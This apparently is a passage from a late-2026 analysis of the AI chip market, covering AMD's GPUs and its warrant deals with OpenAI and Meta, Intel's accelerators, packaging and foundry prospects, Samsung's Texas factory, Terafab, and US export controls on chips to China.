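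OpenAI also had leverage over Nvidia, though not from a chip of its own. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia systems because it could credibly turn to TPUs, though it had not installed any. The saving was Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI, which SemiAnalysis treated as a kind of rebate. Nvidia had spoken of up to $100 billion but committed only $30 billion in February 2026, so the estimate was probably too high. The investment also differs from a price cut because Nvidia can profit from its shares.

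Nvidia's accounts show little sign of discounts. Its gross margin rose slightly in the year to October 2026, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft all expanded their chip programmes. The threat to buy elsewhere is also weak during a shortage. Any concessions to large buyers are more likely to be early deliveries, investments or guarantees, which don't appear in the margin. Microsoft got early access to Vera Rubin, but as one of Nvidia's largest customers it could have got this even without its own Maia chip.

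The companies' use of the chips is better evidence of their purpose. A credible design and perhaps a few thousand samples would be enough for bargaining, without Microsoft moving Copilot onto Maia, Meta deploying hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, or either company reserving capacity by the gigawatt. Peddie notes that Microsoft has not disclosed what share of its AI work Maia will handle, so its October plan is still partly a promise. Even so, leverage looks like a side benefit of programmes meant mainly to obtain more computing power at a lower cost. It could become more valuable once the shortage ends and Nvidia has to compete for orders.

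## AMD: a second seller of GPUs

A company that wants an alternative to Nvidia without designing its own chip can buy AMD's Instinct GPUs. Any customer can order them through server makers such as Dell and HPE and install them in its own data centre, whereas Google and Amazon have offered their accelerators mainly through their own clouds. AMD also makes CPUs, and in the third quarter of 2026 its EPYC server CPUs still brought in more revenue than its Instinct GPUs.

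### More memory on each GPU

AMD entered the AI boom in December 2023 with the MI300X, which had 192 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on Nvidia's H100. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on one MI300X, with 52 gigabytes left for users' caches, but needs two H100s, which must exchange results for every token.

| AMD GPU | Launch | Memory | Nvidia GPU of the same period | Memory |
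|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | 2023 | 192 GB | H100 | 80 GB |
| MI325X | 2024 | 256 GB | H200 | 141 GB |
| MI355X | 2025 | 288 GB | B300 | 288 GB |
| MI455X | 2026 | 432 GB | Rubin | 288 GB |

Nvidia caught up on memory in 2025, and AMD moved ahead again with the MI455X. The extra memory is expensive during a shortage. An MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM4 and a Rubin GPU has eight, so at the reported $560 a stack, AMD pays about $2,200 more for memory per GPU. AMD has a small advantage in wafers, since TSMC makes the MI455X's arithmetic dies at 2 nm and Rubin's at 3 nm.

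It is less clear which GPU reads its memory faster. AMD's specification from January 2026 listed the MI455X's memory bandwidth as 19.6 terabytes a second, less than Rubin's 22. In November AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also claimed a lead in memory bandwidth, according to the AI-assisted Chinese translation of the earnings call in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). Nvidia's reported decision to accept slower HBM4 may explain why her claim conflicts with those figures.

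### From GPUs to the Helios rack

AMD's earlier accelerators had fast links only within a server of eight GPUs, while Nvidia has linked 72 in a rack since its Blackwell generation. To catch up, AMD bought the server maker ZT Systems in 2025, kept its designers and sold its factories. AMD credits the purchase with speeding up the development of Helios, its first complete AI rack, which follows an open specification from Meta.

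AMD's Helios rack has 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 EPYC processors (AMD, *AAI 2026*, 2026). Its GPUs hold about 31 terabytes of HBM, compared with 21 in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. AMD plans new GPUs and racks for 2027 (MI500) and 2028 (MI600), matching Nvidia's yearly schedule.

### ROCm

ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, is open-source software, so customers can inspect and fix it. Its programming interface, HIP, closely resembles CUDA, and a conversion tool can translate most CUDA commands into HIP automatically. The converted program may still run slowly. For example, AMD's accelerators up to the MI355X run threads in groups of 64, while Nvidia's use groups of 32. A kernel written for groups of 32 can leave half of AMD's hardware idle or give wrong results.

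Most developers avoid this work by using PyTorch or a serving program such as vLLM, both of which support the MI455X. AMD is also working with OpenAI on Triton, a language for writing kernels that can run on either company's GPUs. The latest version of the software, ROCm 10, starts large clusters faster and handles failures better during long jobs. It also includes tools that let AI agents find a bottleneck, apply a change and check whether it helped. AMD says this cuts tuning time from weeks to hours.

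### Results for July to September 2026

AMD's third-quarter revenue rose by 45% from a year earlier to $13.4 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Its data-centre revenue grew by 97% to $8.5 billion (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its quarter to October was $107.6 billion, almost 13 times as much.

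AMD's server CPU sales grew faster than its accelerator sales. Su said that server CPU sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled, so the rest of the segment, mostly accelerators, must have grown by less than 97%. AMD does not expect its AI revenue to exceed its server CPU revenue until the fourth quarter. Accelerators therefore brought in less than half of the data-centre total, which is at most about $4.3 billion, or around 4% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. AMD also benefits from some competing accelerators, since OpenAI chose its EPYC processors to run alongside OpenAI's first custom chips.

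AMD's adjusted gross margin was 56%, so it took in $2.27 in revenue for each dollar it spent on production, compared with Nvidia's $3.97. AMD's average includes PC processors and doesn't show what it charges for an MI455X, but it suggests that AMD is used to much thinner margins than Nvidia. AMD's operating profit was about $2.8 billion, or 21% of revenue, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*.

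AMD forecasts revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter. It expects growth of more than 80% in 2027, with server CPU revenue doubling and AI revenue growing even faster. Customers plan to install about 3 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators that year, close to Morgan Stanley's forecast of 3.2 gigawatts for Google's outside sales of TPUs.

Supply could hold this back. Su told analysts that demand exceeded supply and that AMD was working with its suppliers to get more wafers, substrates, packaging and memory. AMD's purchase commitments, which also cover some cloud services and software, totaled $25.7 billion in March 2026, according to its quarterly filing (AMD, 2026). They have probably risen since, but Nvidia's had reached $390 billion by October.

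### OpenAI's warrants

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations. Only the first gigawatt, of the MI450 series to which the MI455X belongs, is a binding commitment. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out several conditions:

1. The first batch of shares vests after AMD has delivered the first gigawatt. The rest vest as purchases increase, and OpenAI gets all of them only at 6 gigawatts.
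2. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600.
3. OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use the vested shares.
4. The warrant expires in October 2030, and OpenAI loses any shares that have not qualified by then.

AMD blacked out the detailed vesting schedule in the public version. The two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes, which is also the simplest way to understand it:

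discount = vested shares × (share price − $0.01) ÷ spending on GPUs

At $600 a share, the price that unlocks the last batch, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD has not published the value of OpenAI's order, but Fortune (2026) put a similar 6-gigawatt agreement with Meta at up to $100 billion. If OpenAI spends the same amount:

160 million × $599.99 ÷ $100 billion ≈ 96%

OpenAI would get back nearly everything it had paid. It could also sell vested shares, which are freely tradeable, to help pay for the next delivery.

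AMD's shareholders would bear the cost of this discount, which would not come out of sales revenue. They would own a smaller part of a much more valuable company. MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake* reports that AMD's shares closed at $164.67 on the last trading day before the announcement. RTÉ put the number of shares at 1.62 billion and the company's value at $267 billion. At $600, those shares would be worth $972 billion, and their owners would still hold 91% of the company after OpenAI received its 160 million. If the share price stayed below the targets, OpenAI would receive few shares or none and pay close to the full price.

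Investors liked the deal at first. AMD's shares opened nearly 35% higher, at $222.24, according to aggregoctt's *AMD to supply 6GW of compute capacity to OpenAI in chip deal*. The rise added about $93 billion to the value of existing shares. At that price, the full warrant would have been worth $36 billion.

### The agreement with Meta

Meta signed an almost identical agreement in February 2026, with 6 gigawatts of GPUs, a warrant for 160 million shares and a final share-price target of $600. It also made a binding commitment for the first gigawatt. If both warrants vest in full, OpenAI and Meta will together own about 16% of AMD.

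On the call where AMD (2026) presented the deal, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why the company had to give away 10% of its equity if the product was so good. He estimated that AMD was giving up about $30 billion in stock for $30–35 billion of net income. The stock is equivalent to a 30% discount on $100 billion of GPUs. But his estimate values all the shares at roughly the price at the time, when the later batches could not have vested.

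Su replied that the agreement would raise earnings per share, and that working closely with Meta would improve AMD's software and future products. ABI Research agrees that most of the progress on ROCm's libraries and kernels should carry over to other customers. This is a reasonable defence of one or two such deals. Su said not every customer was this large, but a third customer buying several gigawatts of GPUs would have good reason to ask for the same terms.

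Meta also gets a version of the MI450 adapted to its own workloads. AMD assembles its GPUs from several smaller dies, so it can change the combination without designing a new chip. Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, said the custom version needed no additional tape-out, the step in which a designer sends a new layout to the foundry. Meta therefore gets some of the benefit of a custom accelerator without spending several hundred million dollars to develop one.

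### What AMD has delivered

Meta had installed hundreds of megawatts of MI300 and MI350 GPUs before the agreement. In November 2026 Su said that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running.

Neither OpenAI nor Meta can have received its first full gigawatt by the end of September. At $100 billion for 6 gigawatts, one gigawatt costs almost $17 billion. AMD's accelerator revenue was at most $4.3 billion in the third quarter, the first in which it shipped the MI455X in volume. That would pay for about a quarter of a gigawatt across all customers. Even at $10 billion per gigawatt, the lowest price consistent with AMD's "double digit billions", it would pay for less than half a gigawatt.

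If its other businesses stay level, AMD's forecast for the fourth quarter implies accelerator revenue of at most about $7.9 billion. At $17 billion per gigawatt, that would cover just under half a gigawatt, so the first shares will probably vest in 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to deploy up to 2 gigawatts, and the agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together total up to 14 gigawatts. At the rate planned for 2027, AMD would need more than four and a half years to deliver all of it.

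### One server compared with a whole rack

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by an industry consortium, compares systems under common rules, although companies submit their own results. In the inference round of April 2026, a server with eight of AMD's MI355X GPUs generated about as many tokens per second as one with eight of Nvidia's B200s when running Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model. The model fits on a single GPU of either kind, so this test barely measures the links between GPUs.

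SemiAnalysis's open inference benchmark, InferenceX, covers larger installations. Its tests from early 2026 used DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model, and measured tokens per second per GPU at different response speeds. In 8-bit arithmetic, the MI355X roughly matched the B200 when both ran the same serving software. AMD fell well behind when engineers combined 4-bit arithmetic with two other techniques, processing prompts and generating answers on separate servers and spreading the model's experts over many GPUs. Each technique worked alone on AMD's hardware, but the software handled the combination badly. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks were far ahead of both types of eight-GPU server at most response speeds.

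Helios should remove much of that disadvantage, but the published comparisons with Vera Rubin come from AMD. The company estimates that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin on Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. It based the estimate on projected rental prices as well as projected speed. If the two racks were equally fast, a 23% lower rent for Helios would account for the whole advantage (1 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1.3), and companies renting out Nvidia's racks could eliminate it by lowering their prices.

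AMD also reports 34 times as many tokens per second from an MI455X as from an MI355X, based on its own measurements and calculations. By AMD's specifications, the MI455X has about 2.5 times the memory bandwidth and about four times the peak 4-bit arithmetic. Most of the gain must therefore come from the rack's links, newer software and the response speeds that AMD chose for the comparison. A customer whose model fits on one GPU should expect a much smaller gain.

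AMD placed no higher than third in SemiAnalysis's later AgentX test, behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3. The test uses long coding sessions, which strain memory and scheduling more than the short requests in older benchmarks.

### Why inference has been easier to win than training

When Meta signed its agreement with AMD, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the deal would provide "efficient inference compute", The Decoder reports. OpenAI also planned to use its first MI450s for inference, where AMD's larger memory helps most.

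Running a finished model on AMD's GPUs also takes less software work than using them for training research. A company can move one model to AMD, tune the few dozen kernels it uses and compare the answers with those from Nvidia's GPUs. If the results are poor, it can send the traffic back to Nvidia's GPUs. In training research, each change to a model's architecture may need a kernel that exists only in CUDA.

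GPU failures matter more in training than in inference because all the GPUs in a training run work on the same job. If each GPU failed once in five years on average, a training run on 20,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 2.2 hours, and each failure could stop the run until it restarted from a saved copy. An inference server with eight GPUs would have a failure every 228 days, and other servers could take over its users. A fault in AMD's drivers or network software that doubled the failure rate would be a minor problem for inference but a serious expense for training.

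AMD's GPUs can train models. The AI company Zyphra used about a thousand MI300Xs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which it presented in November 2025. In an MLPerf test that month, eight MI355Xs took just over ten minutes to fine-tune Llama 2 70B, while eight MI300Xs had needed nearly 28. These results show that AMD's software can handle training at a modest scale, but they are weak evidence about a frontier training run, which uses tens of thousands of GPUs for months.

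### What customers report about switching

On the November call, for example, Su said that an Anthropic engineer using Claude had got Anthropic's latest model running on MI355X racks in a weekend, with strong performance. The claim comes from AMD, which did not give a speed, and the model may still have needed weeks of testing before it could serve customers. Anthropic and AMD have since agreed to use Claude to improve ROCm, which could also help companies without kernel engineers.

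Smaller buyers are also beginning to choose AMD. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that AMD's chips were winning converts even before Jensen Huang resigned. The article mentions Cirrascale, a cloud provider with 25 data centres, which AMD also lists as a Helios customer. A cloud provider has to know that its customers will accept ROCm, AMD's software, so its orders are better evidence of demand among ordinary developers than a frontier lab's orders are.

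Few large buyers have left Nvidia. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all have agreements for other accelerators that are comparable to or bigger than their agreements with AMD. AMD gives them more computing power and another supplier to negotiate with.

### Poor software and late racks

The Decoder wrote at the time of the OpenAI deal that AMD had struggled for years with software and networking. SemiAnalysis made the most detailed case against AMD in December 2024, after five months of testing. By its specifications, the MI300X was about a third faster than the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, but SemiAnalysis found that bugs in AMD's public software made it impossible to train models without help. It got reasonable results only with special versions of the software that AMD's engineers had prepared, and even then the MI300X was usually slower than Nvidia's GPUs.

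Su met SemiAnalysis soon afterwards and accepted much of the criticism. AMD then tested its software more thoroughly and gave outside developers more access to its GPUs. A little over a year later, AMD had improved enough to nearly match the B200 in 8-bit inference. But its trouble with combined techniques shows that it still tends to support new methods later than Nvidia. This delay matters because the best way to serve a model changes every few months.

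SemiAnalysis also predicted in early 2026 that manufacturing delays would push mass production of Helios and its first useful work for customers into the second quarter of 2027. AMD denied this and said it would ship in the second half of 2026. AMD says it has kept to that date and that customers are already running their latest models on the racks. Reuters, cited by 박, reported that Meta was still testing early systems, so some of the first racks may not yet be doing much production work.

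The prediction therefore looks too pessimistic about the first racks but may still be right about large volumes. Even on AMD's schedule, Helios reached customers more than a year after Nvidia's first 72-GPU racks and in the same quarter as Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. In its first quarter of volume shipments, Vera Rubin brought Nvidia over four times the most AMD could have earned from all its accelerators in the third quarter.

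## Intel: a weak accelerator seller with scarce factories

Intel, AMD's long-standing rival in CPUs, has spent ten years trying to sell accelerators and is still not among the five largest designers. It benefits from AI mainly because agents need CPUs. Its Data Center and AI division, which mostly sells Xeon server CPUs, had revenue of $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 78% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Intel also has its own factories for making and packaging advanced chips, which Nvidia, AMD and Google lack.

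### Seven designs in ten years

Intel bought Nervana, a Californian start-up, in 2016, reportedly for about $400 million. In December 2019 it paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, an Israeli company with a competing accelerator called Gaudi, and within weeks it stopped developing Nervana's training chip. Meanwhile, another part of Intel was designing GPUs for data centres.

| Design | Main software | What happened |
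|---|---|---|
| Nervana | neon, nGraph | dropped in 2020 |
| Gaudi | SynapseAI | Gaudi 3 (2024) still on sale |
| Arctic Sound (GPU) | oneAPI | cancelled |
| Ponte Vecchio (GPU) | oneAPI | used in the Aurora supercomputer; Intel cancelled its successor in 2023 |
| Falcon Shores (GPU) | oneAPI | commercial release cancelled in January 2025 |
| Crescent Island (GPU) | oneAPI | first samples planned for late 2026 |
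| Jaguar Shores (GPU) | oneAPI | planned for the longer term |

Arctic Sound reached the stage of working samples with 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and Nasir (2026) describes one in *Intel's long-lost data center prototype 'Arctic Sound' Xe-HP multi-tile GPU surfaces*. Intel planned Falcon Shores as a successor for Gaudi's users that would combine Gaudi's technology with Intel's GPUs. Intel now uses it only for internal development, as Peddie (2026) explains in *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap*.

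Each time Intel changed architecture, customers' earlier software work became useless. Kernels written for Nervana's chip did not run on Gaudi, and Gaudi kernels do not run on Intel's GPUs. A customer that spends $5 million moving its software to Gaudi and saves $2.5 million a year on hardware would break even after two years. If Intel's next chip needs new software at that point, the customer has to spend another $5 million before it has saved anything overall. Nvidia's customers, by contrast, have been able to carry their CUDA programs from one generation to the next since 2006.

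Good hardware did little to help Intel sell Gaudi 3. The chip had 93% of an H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed, 10% more memory bandwidth and 60% more memory. Intel offered it at about $15,600 per chip in sets of eight, when an H100 cost more than $20,000. Intel aimed for $500 million of Gaudi revenue in 2024, or about 32,000 chips at that price. In October 2024 its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said Intel would miss the target and blamed the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that was not easy enough to use.

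Incompatible software was probably only one reason for Gaudi's weak sales. Gaudi 3 also matched the H100 only in the year that Nvidia presented Blackwell. AMD's software was poor in 2024 too, yet AMD sold over $5 billion worth of Instinct GPUs that year, ten times Intel's target. AMD offered more memory than Intel, and its customers could expect the next Instinct GPU to run the same ROCm programs. Customers who knew Intel's record had little reason to expect their Gaudi programs to run on its next accelerator.

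### Crescent Island and its cheaper memory

Crescent Island, which Intel now sells as the GPU D-Series, is a GPU for inference. The 350-watt card can be air-cooled, so it fits in an ordinary server. Intel's version has 160 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, the type of memory found in phones, and partners can build versions with up to 480 gigabytes (Mohan and Jiang, 2026, *Crescent Island*). Phone memory does not need advanced packaging, so Intel avoids the shortages of both HBM and CoWoS.

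The drawback is speed. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* lists 1.3 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, about two-thirds of an H100's, and 1.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about a fifteenth of Rubin's. For the 40-gigabyte model used earlier to compare memory, the limits are:

| | Requests that fit in memory | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each |
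|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (141 GB) | 100 | 3,429 | 34 |
| Crescent Island (160 GB) | 120 | 1,125 | 9 |
| Crescent Island (480 GB) | 440 | 1,375 | 3 |

If the largest version has the same bandwidth, its extra memory can hold more requests, but each would run very slowly. It would do better with mixture-of-experts models, which read only some of their weights for each token, or with agents that leave large caches idle while they wait for a tool to finish. Phone memory is also expensive during a shortage. At the third quarter's average DRAM price, 480 gigabytes would cost about $7,300, more than the reported price of the eight HBM4 stacks on a Rubin GPU.

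The cards also exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for server cards, at about 0.13 terabytes a second, compared with 3.6 for Rubin. Crescent Island therefore suits companies that want to run models on their own premises, and it hardly competes for the frontier labs' orders. Intel has no chip of its own for those orders until Jaguar Shores arrives. Mohan and Jiang's overview of Intel's accelerators for agents even includes the SN50, a chip from the start-up SambaNova.

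### Packaging without a large base

Intel's packaging has better prospects. Its method, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), embeds slivers of silicon in the substrate wherever two dies meet, instead of placing a large base between the chips and the substrate as CoWoS does. The dense wiring between neighbouring dies runs through these bridges, and the other connections go straight down into the substrate. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to bring power to the memory more directly.

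The silicon bridges in TSMC's largest packages still sit in a layer that spans the whole package, so EMIB needs far less wafer area. A package with two processor dies and eight memory stacks needs at least nine bridges. If each bridge is 50 mm², one 300 mm wafer yields about 1,300 of them, enough for about 145 packages. The same wafer yields only 12 CoWoS bases of five exposures each.

EMIB's weak point is the substrate, which is harder to make with silicon inside it. In October 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said an industry-wide shortage of advanced substrates for EMIB was limiting Intel's output of its own Xeon CPUs (Martin 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). Outside customers will need the same substrates, but Schilling reports in *Hot Chips 2026* that Intel is turning away from EMIB in its own CPUs, which would leave more capacity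 for those customers.

Microsoft is the first company to commit publicly to EMIB for chips of its own design. The agreement, announced on 18 November 2026, also covers a long-term supply of Xeons (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). The volume is unknown, and it is unclear whether the deal includes Microsoft's Maia accelerators.

Google's reported order is larger, at more than 3 million TPUs for 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). James also reports that SK Hynix is testing EMIB with its HBM. Three million TPUs would be nearly a year's output at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Neither Google's order nor Microsoft's would add processor dies, because Intel would only package dies that another foundry, usually TSMC, had made.

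### 18A and 14A

Intel's newest process in production, 18A, roughly corresponds to TSMC's 2 nm. Tan said in November that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for it. The customer, whom Intel did not name, will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production (small batches to prove that a process works) in June. Volume production should begin in 2027, according to *인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보"* (권, 2026).

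Intel's new 18A contract may not be its first with an outside customer. Stan (2026) points out in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already announced in August that it would use 18A-P, and that Intel did not explain how the new contract differs. Microsoft said in February 2024 that it would have a chip made on 18A, and Amazon announced a networking chip for AI systems that September. Neither announcement has led to a publicly known product in volume, so the new contract is weak evidence of large orders until Intel gives a quantity.

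Intel's accounts also show that it manufactures little for other companies. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that its foundry division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter, but that Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions from the company's total. If nearly all of those were foundry sales, outside customers paid about $0.4 billion, less than 1% of TSMC's revenue in the same quarter.

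Production is improving. Shilov reports that 70% of 18A chips now work. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that costs have dropped sharply. The foundry lost 28 cents per dollar of revenue, down from about 54 cents a year earlier.

A 70% yield can't be used to estimate the yield of accelerators without knowing the size of the die. If it refers to a laptop die of about 115 mm² and flaws fall at random, only 8% of dies the size of the H100's, 814 mm², would be flawless (0.7 to the power of 814/115). Spare circuits would make many of the others usable. A designer could also use smaller dies, as AMD does, and join them with EMIB. At 200 mm², 54% of dies would be flawless.

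The next process, 14A, is further away. In October Intel released version 0.9 of its design kit, the files and rules that customers need to design a chip. Blackwood found no new high-volume customer for 14A in Intel's results. A customer that started designing a leading accelerator with this kit would need at least a year to finish, and would be very unlikely to have the chip in volume production before 2028.

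### The US government and Nvidia as shareholders

The US government invested $8.9 billion in Intel in August 2025 for about 10% of the company, and Nvidia agreed the next month to invest $5 billion for about 4%, according to the finance site Parameter. Most of the government's investment came from grants it had already awarded to Intel. Intel has since raised $23 billion by selling shares to the public, which has reduced both percentages unless the two shareholders bought more.

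Nvidia's investment came with a plan for Intel to design CPUs that connect directly to Nvidia's GPUs, but it did not include an order for Intel's factories. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had tested Intel's 18A process but had not gone further. The government has a strategic interest in a second American source of advanced chips and could press companies to use Intel, but neither its stake nor Nvidia's obliges anyone to order wafers from Intel.

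### Terafab

Terafab is Elon Musk's plan for chip factories that would supply only his own companies, Tesla and SpaceX (which now includes xAI). Intel joined in April 2026 to help design, make and package the chips. It was still the only named partner in October, when Musk confirmed that he was also talking to TSMC (Shilov, 2026, *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*). TSMC soon acknowledged the talks but insisted on keeping control of any factory (Chen, 2026, *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*).

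Musk's stated aim for Terafab is a terawatt of computing capacity a year. At about a kilowatt per chip, that would be a billion chips a year, 50 times as many as the five largest designers had shipped in total by the end of 2025, so the aim is not a useful forecast. At TSMC's pace of construction, a factory begun in late 2026 would reach full output in late 2029 at the earliest. It would then help other buyers only indirectly, because Musk's companies would no longer compete with them for TSMC's capacity. If TSMC ran the factory, Terafab would increase investment in chip production without adding a competitor.

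### Samsung's factory in Texas

Samsung already makes 2 nm chips and has more outside business than Intel. Its foundry earns about an eleventh of TSMC's revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. That would be around $4 billion a quarter, though some of it comes from other parts of Samsung. Its 2 nm yield is reportedly near 55%, too low to make a profit. That figure can be compared with Intel's 70% only if the dies are the same size.

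Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, stood unfinished through 2024 because of poor yields and a lack of customers. Trial production is due by the end of 2026 and mass production in 2027. The main customer is Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for its AI6 chip. Volume production of that chip has reportedly slipped by about six months, to late 2027.

Samsung aims for a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, enough silicon for about 18.6 million processors a year the size of a B200. If half of them worked, it would have 9.3 million working chips a year, nearly as many AI chips as Nvidia had shipped in total by the end of 2025. Samsung will not reach that output in its first year, and it has to supply Tesla first.

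### Signed orders and reported interest

| Customer | Order | Status | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | EMIB packaging | signed | undisclosed |
| Unnamed company | Intel 18A-P | signed | undisclosed |
| Socionext | Intel 18A-P | announced by the customer | undisclosed |
| Tesla | Samsung 2 nm | signed | $16.5 billion up to 2033 |
| Google | EMIB packaging | press report | over 3 million TPUs in 2028 |
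| Apple | Intel 18A-P | press reports | unknown |
| Anthropic | chip made by Samsung | press report | unknown |

None of the signed orders is known to be for a data-centre accelerator that will ship in large numbers before 2028. Microsoft's order might be, and *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026) confirms that that order is separate from the 18A-P contract.

Intel could ease TSMC's packaging shortage sooner than its wafer shortage. James reports that CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, is sold out through 2027, and a chip designer can have Intel package TSMC's dies if it plans for Intel's EMIB technology from the start. But extra packaging adds few accelerators as long as 3 nm wafers are the tighter limit. It will help more in 2027 and 2028, when TSMC's new 3 nm factories start producing dies that need packaging.

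Moving the processor dies themselves takes much longer. TSMC's design files do not work in another company's factory because the transistors, wiring rules and standard circuit blocks differ. The designer has to redo the physical layout and test the result, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The unnamed 18A-P customer may have started early enough to get chips in late 2027, but a company that chooses Intel or Samsung now should not count on volume production before 2028.

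Intel's own CPUs will also compete for its capacity. Tan calls a larger supply of Xeons his immediate priority. In October an explosion killed two workers and shut one of Intel's factories in Israel. The slump in PCs could help foundry customers a little, because Intel makes its newest laptop chips on 18A and expects its PC chip sales to fall by 20% in the fourth quarter. But Intel would probably give any spare wafers to Xeons first.

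## Huawei: designing chips without access to the leading factories

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, can sell more of its Ascend accelerators than it can produce, whereas Intel has advanced factories but few buyers for its accelerators. US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, and Huawei's main foundry, SMIC of Shanghai, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines.

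### US export controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its limit for chips combined arithmetic speed with the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its GPUs with slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with limits based on total processing performance (TPP):

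TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed but more memory bandwidth, so it was still useful for inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to sell to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries.

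In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM and more chipmaking tools. Policy on finished chips then changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce. The new administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

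The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further in January 2026. BIS now considers individual applications to sell China chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, while the B300 exceeds both. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American users or delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

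The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to only about 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide that much have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-headquartered users. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

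Another part of the rule makes it harder for foundries to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted accelerator. Huawei had exploited the earlier, looser requirements in 2024, when it bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, according to Epoch AI.

### What Nvidia can sell in China

Few H200s reached China at first, partly because Chinese companies need Beijing's permission to import them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries that summer, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

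The two governments' conditions are hard to meet at the same time. The American rule allows case-by-case review only for users in Macau or China, which under American export rules includes Hong Kong, and presumes refusal for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. A buyer that has to keep its chips outside the mainland therefore has few options beyond Macau and Hong Kong.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, and has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If these were all H200s at $24,000 to $30,000 each, China got 80,000 to 100,000 chips. In its forecast for the following quarter, Nvidia assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103%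 YoY* (2026).

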